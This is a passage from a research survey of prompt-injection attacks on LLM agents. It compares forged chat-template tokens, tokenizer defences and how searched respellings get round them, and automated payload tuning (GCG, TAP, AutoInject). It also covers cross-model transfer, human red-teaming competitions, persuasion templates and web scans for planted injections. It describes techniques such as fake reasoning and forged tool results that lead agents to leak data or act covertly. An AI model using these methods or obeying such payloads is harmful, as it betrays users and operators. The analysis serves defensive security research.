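The researchers tested each model on 400 InjecAgent cases of "direct harm", in which the injected command calls a harmful tool, and 400 of "data stealing", in which it sends out the user's data. They repeated every test three to five times and counted a gap as established only if it was statistically significant in every run.

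| Model | Attack | Plain role labels | Split markers | Matched control | Reserved tokens | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
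| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |

Removing the reserved tokens lowered attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of the four model families. The control stayed within 1.7 points of the original attack, so the extra length had little effect. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, the split markers did worse than plain role labels such as "System:".

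Qwen3-8B behaved differently because it also responded strongly to the markers' text. Capitalising one letter in each split marker reduced direct-harm success by 39 points on Qwen3-8B, but by less than 5 points or not at all on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS.

Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts, and this seems to help attacks that use split markers. With reasoning turned off, success with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while success with reserved tokens rose slightly, so the gap between them widened from 8 to 50 points. Zhan and colleagues suggest that a reserved token signals a new turn immediately, whereas split markers are ordinary text from which the model has to work out the supposed change of speaker.

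Qwen3's gap isn't fixed at 8 points. Two other forged texts gave gaps of about zero and 19 points on the same model, compared with 55 and 62 on Llama-3.1. The larger Qwen3-32B had a gap of 18 points with the original text.

The gaps were smaller in AgentDojo's complete tasks, at 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. Attacks succeed less often there to begin with, so their success rate has less room to fall. In banking tasks on Llama-3.1, for example, splitting the markers cut the success rate from 22.5% to 6.7%.

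Further tests traced the effect to the vector at the marker's position. On Llama-3.1, the researchers kept every token in place but swapped the vector that each forged marker fed into the model. Replacing it with the average vector of the marker's ordinary fragments cut the success rate from 98.2% to 58.4%. Replacing it with the vector of a different reserved token gave 96.1%, so the effect doesn't depend on having exactly the right marker.

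Models seem to acquire this sensitivity when developers train them to follow instructions. The researchers compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. All three tuned versions favoured the attacker's tool more strongly when the markers were reserved tokens, but none of the base models did.

### Why an earlier study found no effect

Deng, Xiao and colleagues had made almost the same comparison on Qwen3-8B in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (February 2026). Splitting the markers into single characters lowered the probability of the attacker's tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%, while removing the brackets lowered it to 0.05%. The researchers concluded that the attack depends on the tag-like shape of the text rather than on the special tokens.

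Zhan and colleagues attribute Deng and colleagues' near-zero change for Qwen3-8B to how it was measured. Deng and colleagues had looked only at cases where their attack worked and a plain injection failed, and they recorded a probability that was already at its ceiling. When Zhan and colleagues used the same kind of measurement on their own cases, the probability for Qwen3-8B also barely changed, from 99.998% to 99.860%. For Llama-3.1, it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

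When Qwen3-8B ran normally, splitting the markers into single characters lowered the attack's success by 54 points. The probability test probably didn't match this result because the version used here starts a tool call on the model's behalf and then checks which tool it would name. A model may assign a high probability to the attacker's tool at that point even if it would never have called a tool on its own.

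The earlier result about brackets still stands. It also fits the later finding that Qwen3-8B responds strongly to the text of the markers.

### Markers or style

Ye and colleagues put much more weight on style. Their evidence comes from role probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state and estimate which role the model assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in the markers of five roles, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

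They then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening. The probes identified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% with the correct markers, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user markers. The pattern held in 200 real conversations on four models. The probes still identified user-style text inside tool markers as user text with a probability of 76–88%.

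Style also affected what the models did. In one attack, the researchers added fake reasoning, written to sound like the target model's own, to harmful requests. The attack succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% when another model reworded the reasoning and kept its argument. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate was 2% for commands the probe rated least like user text and 70% for those it rated most like user text.

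This evidence is compatible with Zhan and colleagues' results. One group changed the wording, and the other changed the tokens while keeping every character the same. Each showed that the factor it changed matters, without ruling out the other. The claim that style overrides markers also comes from probes that tested genuine markers around a whole message. The forged markers stood right next to the injected command, where they may have more influence.

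The choice of models may explain more of the disagreement. The probe experiments used two GPT-oss models, Nemotron-3 and a Qwen3 model, but not Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 or Seed-OSS. Qwen3 is the family in which Zhan and colleagues found that text accounted for most of the effect. Running the probes on prompts with identical characters but different tokens would be a more direct test, but neither group did this.

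Yang and colleagues independently tested the effect of markers on five models, two of which (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-oss-20b) also appear in the other groups' tests. Each model did simple text tasks, such as judging sentiment, while an injected command told it to output a fixed string. When the system message contained only the task, the command succeeded 62.4% of the time without markers. Imitating a new turn with marker text encoded as ordinary tokens raised this by 30.4 points to 92.8%, and using the real reserved tokens added only 7.1 more, for 99.9%. With a differently worded command, the imitation added 7.0 points and the reserved tokens added nothing further.

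However, the models obeyed so often in this test that the reserved tokens had little room to add anything. The researchers then added a warning to the system message, telling the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore instructions in it. The results now differed sharply between families:

| Model, with the warning | No markers | Marker text as ordinary tokens | Reserved tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
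| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

On Llama-3.1 and Ministral, the warning stopped nearly all plain injections but almost none of those with reserved tokens. On GPT-oss-20b, it stopped no injections, so the table can't show whether that model is sensitive to reserved tokens.

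Reserved tokens mattered more when the attacker forged a tool result than when the attacker forged a user turn. When the system message contained only the task, encoding the markers as ordinary tokens cut the forged tool result's success rate from 66.2% to 14.5% on Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral, the only other model with a tool role, resisted the attack with either encoding.

Work on self-correction offers weaker evidence about genuine role labels. Chen, Su and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B maths problems with a mistake placed in its own reasoning, and the model explicitly rejected the mistake 16.7% of the time. The rate rose to 40.0% when they repeated the mistake in a plain wrapper with no role, and to 70.0% when they put it in a system message labelled as memory. They attribute the 30-point difference between those two conditions to the role. But a system message with a nonsense label reached only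 30.0%, less than the plain wrapper, so the word "memory" probably accounts for much of the difference. Each figure comes from only 30 problems.

The studies suggest that models use both reserved tokens and the look of the text to judge who is speaking, and that model families weigh these cues differently. Reserved tokens are a very strong cue for Llama-3.1, and apparently for GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS. Qwen models rely more on what the text looks like, at least when they can reason about it.

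### Encoding markers as ordinary text

If forged markers get much of their effect from reserved tokens, the server can weaken them by not producing those tokens from outside text. The usual method is a setting in Hugging Face's tokenizer software that encodes special tokens as ordinary text. It needs no retraining, and the split-marker results above give an estimate of how much it helps.

The setting applies only to tokens listed as "special" in a model's configuration, and developers often leave tool-related markers off that list. Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which use 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, covering 255 models, the setting misses markers for tool calls, tool results or reasoning. This gap is important because agents receive most outside text as tool results.

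Yang and colleagues got a similar result with a somewhat different sample and test. With the setting turned on, forgery was still possible on 56.6% of the 256 tokenizers they tested. The share was 85% for Qwen models and zero for the few models from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

Attackers can use the markers that the setting misses, though these are less effective. On the four models that Zhan and colleagues tested, forgeries made only of tool-related markers succeeded 9 to 20 percentage points more often because the markers were reserved tokens. They succeeded 18 to 51 percentage points less often than forged system messages.

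Both groups built a more complete version of the defence. It encodes outside text with a copy of the tokenizer that cannot turn marker text into reserved tokens, and the server adds the genuine markers separately. Yang and colleagues tried 16,415 altered versions of marker strings. Without a defence, 27.3% produced a reserved token, compared with 5.1% with the usual setting and none with their tokenizer. Accuracy on ordinary tasks was almost unchanged, at 88.9% compared with 89.1%. The version by Zhan and colleagues did not change any of the 545 harmless AgentDojo tool outputs they checked.

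Deleting marker text also prevents the forgery, but it damages legitimate documents, such as a programmer's guide to chat templates. Changing only the encoding leaves the text intact, though it requires the operator to control the tokenizer and track which parts of the prompt came from outside.

The defence can also backfire. In Yang and colleagues' tests without the warning, encoding forged system messages as ordinary text raised their average success rate from 46.9% to 68.0%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9%. Markers encoded as text don't create a real turn boundary, so the injected command stays inside the user's turn, where the model may be more likely to follow it.

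A larger problem is that substitutes for reserved tokens exist. Some ordinary text has a similar effect on the model, and no tokenizer setting removes it. Zhan and colleagues first tried six simple respellings of the markers, then searched more than 100 candidates per model and tested the best one on new cases. These are the direct-harm success rates:

| Model | No defence | Defence, simple respellings | Defence, after a search |
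|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

The defence works well against copied markers on three of the four models, but a determined attacker recovers most of the lost attack success. The search used few resources by the standards of this field, although part of it required the model's weights.

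Training a model to represent instructions and data differently may protect it better. Yang and colleagues tested a model trained with ASIDE, which rotates the vectors of data tokens. None of their four attacks succeeded more than 0.3% of the time, with or without the tokenizer defence. However, the ASIDE model answered only 74.7% of attack-free tasks correctly, compared with 86.1% for the comparison model without that training.

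## Wording tuned to one model, and whether it works on others

Forged markers change who seems to be speaking. Attackers can also tune the ordinary words of the attack fragment, such as the stated reason for the command or the kind of document the fragment imitates. People do this by trial and error, and software can do it much faster. Attackers often don't know which model will read a planted email, so text tuned to one model is much more useful to them if it also works on others.

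### What the search maximises

Hofer and colleagues treat the search as an optimisation problem. Let c be everything in the prompt that the attacker doesn't control, s the planted text, and y the response the attacker wants. The attacker looks for

s* = argmax P(y | c, s)

which is the text s that makes the response y most probable. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A three-token response with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36.

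For the target output y in their gradient attack, Hofer and colleagues chose a sentence agreeing to carry out the command instead of the exact tool call, because tool calls are long and one wrong character can break them. The sentence worked better in a smaller test, but a model can produce this sentence and then call the wrong tool or none at all.

An attacker who doesn't know the user's task can maximise the sum over a set of sample tasks:

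s* = argmax Σᵢ P(yᵢ | cᵢ, s)

A single text then has to work in every context cᵢ. In the office example, it would have to work whether the employee asks about travel costs or tomorrow's meetings.

### Three ways to search

GCG, the gradient method, needs the model's weights. This version leaves the command in plain words and surrounds it with tuned tokens that mostly look like gibberish.

TAP, in which one language model writes payloads and another judges the target's responses, produces readable text. TAP can't compute P(y | c, s), so the judge scores how willing the agent seems to follow the command, from 1 to 10. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the judge recognised every attack that succeeded, but only 52% of the attacks it rated as successes had worked. The writing model may also refuse the task. In some of Hofer and colleagues' runs, it produced a payload that warned the target not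 to trust it.

Reinforcement learning changes the writer itself. TAP's writer keeps the same weights throughout and improves only by reading feedback, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that successful wordings become more likely. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, trained a small open model this way and called the method AutoInject. It tests a group of candidate texts and compares their rewards:

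advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then favours wordings with a positive advantage. But early candidates nearly always fail, and training can't learn from a set of rewards that are all zero. AutoInject therefore has another model judge whether each candidate looks more likely to succeed than the best text so far, and adds that model's confidence to the reward. Suppose four candidates all fail but receive confidence scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Their advantages are about −1.6, 0, 0.5 and 1.1, so training can favour the last two before any attack has worked.

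### Model-written payloads compared with gradient search

In June 2026, Hofer and colleagues compared TAP and GCG on AgentDojo. They took five ordinary tasks and four malicious ones from each of AgentDojo's four domains (office work, banking, travel and Slack) and combined them into 80 task pairs. GPT-5 wrote TAP's payloads.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, tuned to one task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
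| TAP, tuned to many tasks | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| GCG, tuned to one task | 23.0% | under 1% |
| GCG, tuned to many tasks | 24.1% | under 1% |

GPT-5's weights aren't public, so the GCG figures for GPT-5 come from strings tuned on open models. The TAP figures come from payloads tuned against GPT-5 itself.

The advantage of model-written text depends heavily on which model writes it. When GPT-5-mini wrote the payloads, those meant to work across many tasks succeeded only 10.7% of the time on Qwen3-4B, less than half as often as GCG. The rate for payloads tuned to one task fell much less, to 36.6%. Writing one text that works across many tasks seems to need a more capable model.

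GCG's gradients may have contributed very little. In two of the domains, Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient's suggested swaps with random ones, and the success rate was about 33%, compared with about 25% for the normal version. They suspect that the probability of the target response changes too erratically from one token swap to the next for gradients to help. They limited how much computation each search could use, so these results don't show how well GCG would do with much more.

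Different kinds of wording worked on the two target models. On Qwen3-4B, text that claimed authority or declared the earlier task cancelled often worked on the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored such text and continued with the user's task. The payloads that worked on GPT-5 presented the harmful action as part of that task. One type imitated a bill with the attacker's payment details, and another described the action as a required step before the user's request. GPT-5 also often asked the user a question instead of acting, which stopped the attack.

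Hofer and colleagues also report a "four-attempt" success rate, which is easy to misread. They ran each search four times from different starting points, then tested each resulting payload six times, for 24 tests per task pair. The ordinary success rate is the share of all these tests that succeeded, while the four-attempt rate is the share of task pairs in which at least one attack succeeded. On GPT-5, the four-attempt rate was 30% for TAP tuned to many tasks and about 14% for TAP tuned to one.

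A rate of 30% is possible only if "four attempts" also counts repeated tests. With an average success rate of 4.7%, four single tests per pair could produce successes in at most 18.8% of pairs, even if no pair had more than one success. An attacker who plants one payload and gets one chance should expect a success rate closer to 4.7%.

The many-task payloads also worked nearly as well on new tasks, at least on the weaker model. The researchers left the travel domain out of the search, and TAP's success there dropped only slightly on Qwen3-4B but fell to zero on GPT-5.

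### What reinforcement learning added

Chen and colleagues compared AutoInject with six handwritten templates on AgentDojo. It could query the target up to 260 times for each task pair.

| Model | Best handwritten template | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking only) | 5.7% | 12.6% |

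The templates were the same for every task pair, while AutoInject ran a new search for each one, so part of its advantage comes from having more tries. A further test on the banking tasks separates the effect of more tries from that of training. An untrained writer that kept its best attempt succeeded 90.5% of the time on GPT-4.1-nano, compared with 97.7% for the full method. On GPT-5-nano, the rates were 17.4% and 36.6%. Training therefore helped mainly against the harder target, since repeated guessing was enough against the easier one.

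AutoInject's lead over TAP is less certain. Chen and colleagues list 42.5% for AutoInject on Qwen3-4B and 36.6% for TAP, but that TAP figure used GPT-5-mini as the writer. With GPT-5, TAP reached 44.6%.

The method can also reward texts that let the user's own task succeed. GPT-5-nano completed 90.2% of user tasks under attack, compared with 80.4% without an attack. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to this reward. Repeated tries probably helped too, because the search stopped once it found a text with which both the user's task and the attacker's succeeded. Such an attack would be hard for a user to notice, but tuning for it requires a test system where the attacker can see whether the user's task succeeded.

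AutoInject also worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model that Meta trained to resist injections. On a small set of difficult tasks, it succeeded 21.9% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the best handwritten template. Training against known kinds of injection protected the model much better against the templates than against text tuned to it.

### Machine-tuned text on other models

Hofer and colleagues took GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models, using 20 task pairs and no further tuning.

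| Target | Tuned to one task | Tuned to many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (original target) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Success roughly halved on the larger Qwen models and almost disappeared outside the family. Some of the success within the family may be due to the plain command inside each string, since an untuned command worked 11% of the time on Qwen3-4B. The researchers didn't test whether TAP's readable payloads transfer, so their conclusion that attacks tuned on small open models fail on frontier models is based on the GCG results.

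AutoInject's texts transferred much less predictably. Chen and colleagues tuned a few texts on GPT-5-nano, then tried them with the same malicious command across 16 banking tasks and with eight task pairs from all four domains.

| Target | Same command, banking tasks | Eight mixed task pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (original target) | not reported | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 20.0% |
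| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 55.8% |

In the mixed test, the texts did better on every other model than on the one they were tuned to. This result reflects how vulnerable each model is more than how closely the texts fit a particular model. Gemini 2.5 Flash's two rates also differ greatly, so the choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of model. The texts that produced its higher rate also left the agent completing the user's own task only 6.7% of the time.

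An earlier reinforcement-learning method, RL-Hammer, never succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Flash in either setting, although Chen and colleagues trained it on the same source model. Transfer rates for machine-tuned text therefore vary. AutoInject kept producing one odd word pattern that worked for up to 70 task pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the researchers trace the pattern to examples they had given the model that writes the payloads.

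### A public competition

People also write payloads. In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026).

The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit that message from the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. Participants could see the conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, advantages a real attacker usually lacks.

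Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attempts include every failed experiment, so these rates don't measure how often a finished payload works. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Success rates varied widely among models with similar scores on a hard science test, which suggests that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

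Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for a single-turn attack because the participants knew so much. That seems too strong, given a later test by OpenAI. In an internal copy of the competition, OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants.

The researchers had language models sort the attempts into 27 techniques. Fake reasoning, written to look like the agent's own thoughts, had the highest success rate at 4.3%. It was among the three most successful techniques for OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and the open-weight group. Forged syntax and delimiters also did particularly well on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, while the other leading techniques for open-weight models ranked lower overall. These differences are small, since all but three of the 27 techniques succeeded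 between 3.0% and 4.3% of the time. The average attempt also combined about four techniques, so the figures can't isolate the effect of any one. Most of the models ran with reasoning turned off, which may affect how well fake reasoning works.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

| Attacks that had worked on | Number | Success on other models |
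|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on the others |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that worked on a resistant model usually also worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The researchers infer that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

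They also looked for near-identical texts that had worked in many places. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Its template presents the whole conversation as a simulation and claims to control it. This is good evidence that one template can work widely, but it doesn't show how reliably, because the group contains only successes and the number of failures is unknown. One participant wrote all 63, so the breadth probably reflects in part how persistently that person reused the template.

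### The same attacks on six models

TRAP avoids some of these problems by running the same attacks on every model. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines 18 ordinary web tasks with 35 readable templates to make 630 attacks, and plants them on copies of sites such as Gmail and LinkedIn. An attack succeeds if the agent clicks a planted button or link. This criterion is easier to meet than AgentDojo's, which requires the agent to call the right tool with the right arguments.

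The table shows how many attacks worked on each model, and what share of those also worked on the others.

| Worked on | Successes out of 630 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-oss-120b | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | – | 90% | 79% | 81% | 89% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 56% | – | 72% | 70% | 84% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 33% | 48% | – | 60% | 76% | 39% |
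| GPT-oss-120b | 171 | 38% | 52% | 67% | – | 76% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 26% | 39% | 54% | 48% | – | 29% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 57% | 78% | 72% | 68% | 77% | – |

In TRAP, as in the competition, attacks seem to transfer well from strong models to weak ones and poorly in the other direction. In TRAP, 71 attacks worked on both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They make up 89% of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5 but only 26% of the 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Any two models with different attack success rates would show this kind of imbalance, whatever the reason for the overlap, because the shared attacks are a larger fraction of the smaller total.

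Seventy-two attacks worked on both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the other, about 16 would have. Attacks that worked on one model were therefore more likely to work on the other, even though the models come from different developers.

The wording may not be why the successful attacks on GPT-5 and Claude overlapped. Planted buttons worked far more often than links, and accounted for 77 of GPT-5's 80 successes and 113 of Claude's 128. If about half of the attacks used buttons, this difference alone would raise the expected overlap from 16 to about 28. Some tasks were probably also easier to hijack than others on every model, which would raise it further.

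Korgul and colleagues also built each template around one of seven principles of human persuasion. Templates that claimed other people had already complied worked about 32% of the time on average across the six models, and those that appealed to a shared identity about 18%. The most effective principle varied by model. GPT-5 was most vulnerable to claims that others had complied and appeals to consistency, Gemini 2.5 Flash to offers of something in return, and DeepSeek-R1 to authority.

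Fitting the wording to the user's task helped on most models. The researchers rewrote up to a fifth of the text for two tasks so that it mentioned what the user had asked for. The average success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on the calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on the food-delivery task, though with only 35 attacks per model on each task. An attacker who can guess the question but not the model may gain more from tuning the wording to the question than to a model.

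### Family quirks or common weaknesses

The case for family-specific payloads goes as follows:

1. Each developer trains its models with its own data, chat format and safety examples.
2. A search keeps any change that makes the target more likely to obey, including changes that exploit peculiarities of that training.
3. Other families lack those peculiarities, so the text should fail on them.

The case for a common weakness starts from what the models share:

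1. Developers train all these models to follow instructions and to use whatever in the prompt helps with the task.
2. A payload can present its command as a legitimate instruction or as a necessary part of the task.
3. That presentation relies on behaviour found in every family, so the text should work on many of them.

Both arguments could be right about different payloads. Gibberish tokens have no meaning that another model would be likely to respond to in the same way, while a fake bill means much the same to any model that can read one. The studies partly fit this explanation:

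| Study | Kind of payload | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Hofer and colleagues | Tuned tokens around a plain command | 22–36% within the family, mostly under 2% outside it |
| Chen and colleagues | Learned text after a fixed instruction | 2–56% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Text written by people | 0–81% |
| Korgul and colleagues | Fixed persuasive templates | 26–90% |

But the studies also used different models, tasks and definitions of success, and none tested both kinds of payload under the same conditions. The kind of text also can't fully explain whether a payload works on other models, because the competition produced 95 human-written attacks that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models.

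A simpler explanation would be that some models are easier to fool. The GCG strings failed on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose developers' models also resisted most human-written attacks. The strings worked on larger Qwen models, and a different Qwen model, Qwen3 VL 235B, was the most vulnerable in the competition's transfer test. Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash are some evidence that model family does matter, because readable attacks often worked on it in other studies while the strings mostly failed. A better test would be to try strings tuned on Qwen against several vulnerable models from other developers.

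The competition's evidence for a common weakness has its own problems. Opus 4.5 is very hard to attack, so an attack that beats it should do well on easier models even if it exploits several unrelated weaknesses. Researchers also can't treat the 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 as a fair sample of what people write.

Participants also reused attacks across models. Someone could develop a template on a weak model, adapt it until it worked on Opus 4.5, and have the result recorded as an Opus attack. Its success on the weak model would then show only that it still worked on the model it was developed on. The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts, so a few people's habits could affect results throughout the table.

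Successful attacks often failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, the success rate on reruns was as low as about 50%. Because each attack ran only once per model, a failure on a different model might be due to chance rather than a sign that the attack doesn't transfer. Repeats also affect the average success rates. Of the 2,679 attacks, 2.5% (about 67) succeeded on Opus 4.5, but at least 22 of those had probably already succeeded on it before. Its rate for attacks that first succeeded on other models would then be no more than about 1.7%.

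The evidence that models share some weakness is fairly good, mainly because TRAP found so much overlap with a fixed set of attacks. The evidence that gibberish strings are tied to one model family is also reasonable, though it comes from a single source model. An operator who switches to another developer's model shouldn't assume that readable payloads will stop working.

### Results for newer models

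Most of the models in these studies have successors. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results from OpenAI's August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 system card, the safety report published with the model. When GPT-Red attacked the Sol version directly, in the user's role, about 0.05% of attempts succeeded. Instructions hidden in emails, files or tool results worked more often, at 3.77% for Sol and 3.32% and 2.94% for the other two versions, Terra and Luna.

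Injections' success against Claude Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the setting, according to VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's February 2026 system card. In a restricted coding environment, injections never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. If every case had carried the same independent 17.8% risk, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded, so some cases must have been much harder than others.

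Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, had the lowest attack success rate yet on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan. The figures here describe models older than those covered by Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later.

It would be a mistake to rank models by putting these numbers side by side, because they count different things:

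| Result | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 | All attempts by competition participants, including failed experiments |
| 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 | Attacks that had already worked on at least one model |
| 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts in OpenAI's own indirect tests |
| 78.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 | At least one success in 200 attempts, in a graphical interface |
| 84% for GPT-5.1 | Scenarios in which GPT-Red found a successful attack |

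The two figures for Opus 4.5 differ by a factor of five. OpenAI's rates for Sol, Terra and Luna are more comparable with one another, but TechRepublic notes that they don't measure the probability of a real breach.

Even a model's rank can change greatly between tests. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, ran the same 1,068 readable attacks on 28 models. Grok 4 was by far the most vulnerable, leaking a company secret in 72.4% of cases. But in the competition's transfer test, it was among the most resistant models, close to OpenAI's and behind only Anthropic's. Seven of the 28 models scored below 0.2%, including the two from Amazon. A low score might mean that a model resisted the injection, or only that it couldn't find the secret and send it out. Rall and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and vulnerability.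 Some templates that had been public since 2023 still worked.

Comparisons within one test are safer. In the competition's transfer test, 45% of the attacks worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The older model was at a disadvantage because participants had already used 344 of the attacks successfully against it. But even if all of those worked again, about 37% of the remaining attacks would have worked too, so the newer model seems considerably more resistant.

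## What has been found on the live web

The payloads researchers have found on public websites are mostly short, plain commands that aren't written for any particular system. The few signs of tuning are search-engine keywords and some terms that only one vendor's products recognise. In the laboratory, by contrast, researchers tune payloads to a retriever or model they have chosen.

### Google's scan

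In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for known kinds of injection in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion web pages. Software first looked for stock phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Google then used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fit the rest of the page. Finally, people checked the results.

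Most of the phrase matches were false positives, many in research papers, blog posts and security articles that quote injections to explain them. Google sorted most of the real injections into six groups. Some were pranks, such as a hidden instruction to change tone. Others requested useful context in AI summaries, promoted a business, or tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. The two malicious groups were attempts to steal data and attempts to delete files.

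Google considered the malicious injections crude. It saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. Most of the people who wrote the injections seemed to be experimenting or joking on their own sites.

Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google gives no counts, so the number could have risen from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each snapshot.

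The scan left out most social media because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or forbid crawlers. Common Crawl archives only public pages, so the scan also left out private email and internal company files.

None of Google's examples shows tuning to a model family or a retriever. The promotional injections instruct an assistant that has already opened the page to recommend the business, so they are attack fragments rather than trigger fragments. They are easy to mistake for retrieval tuning because Google files them under search-engine optimisation.

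### How common injections are

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) provide the counts that Google's post lacks. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 stock phrases, reviewed all 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 (43%) as injections. These were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million, and on only 285 of 24.8 million hosts. The researchers found more injections in two catalogues of internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387.

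Site operators placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections. Only 1.8% were in comments or other user posts. Many injections in the full set were defensive. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to make AI bots reveal themselves. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets.

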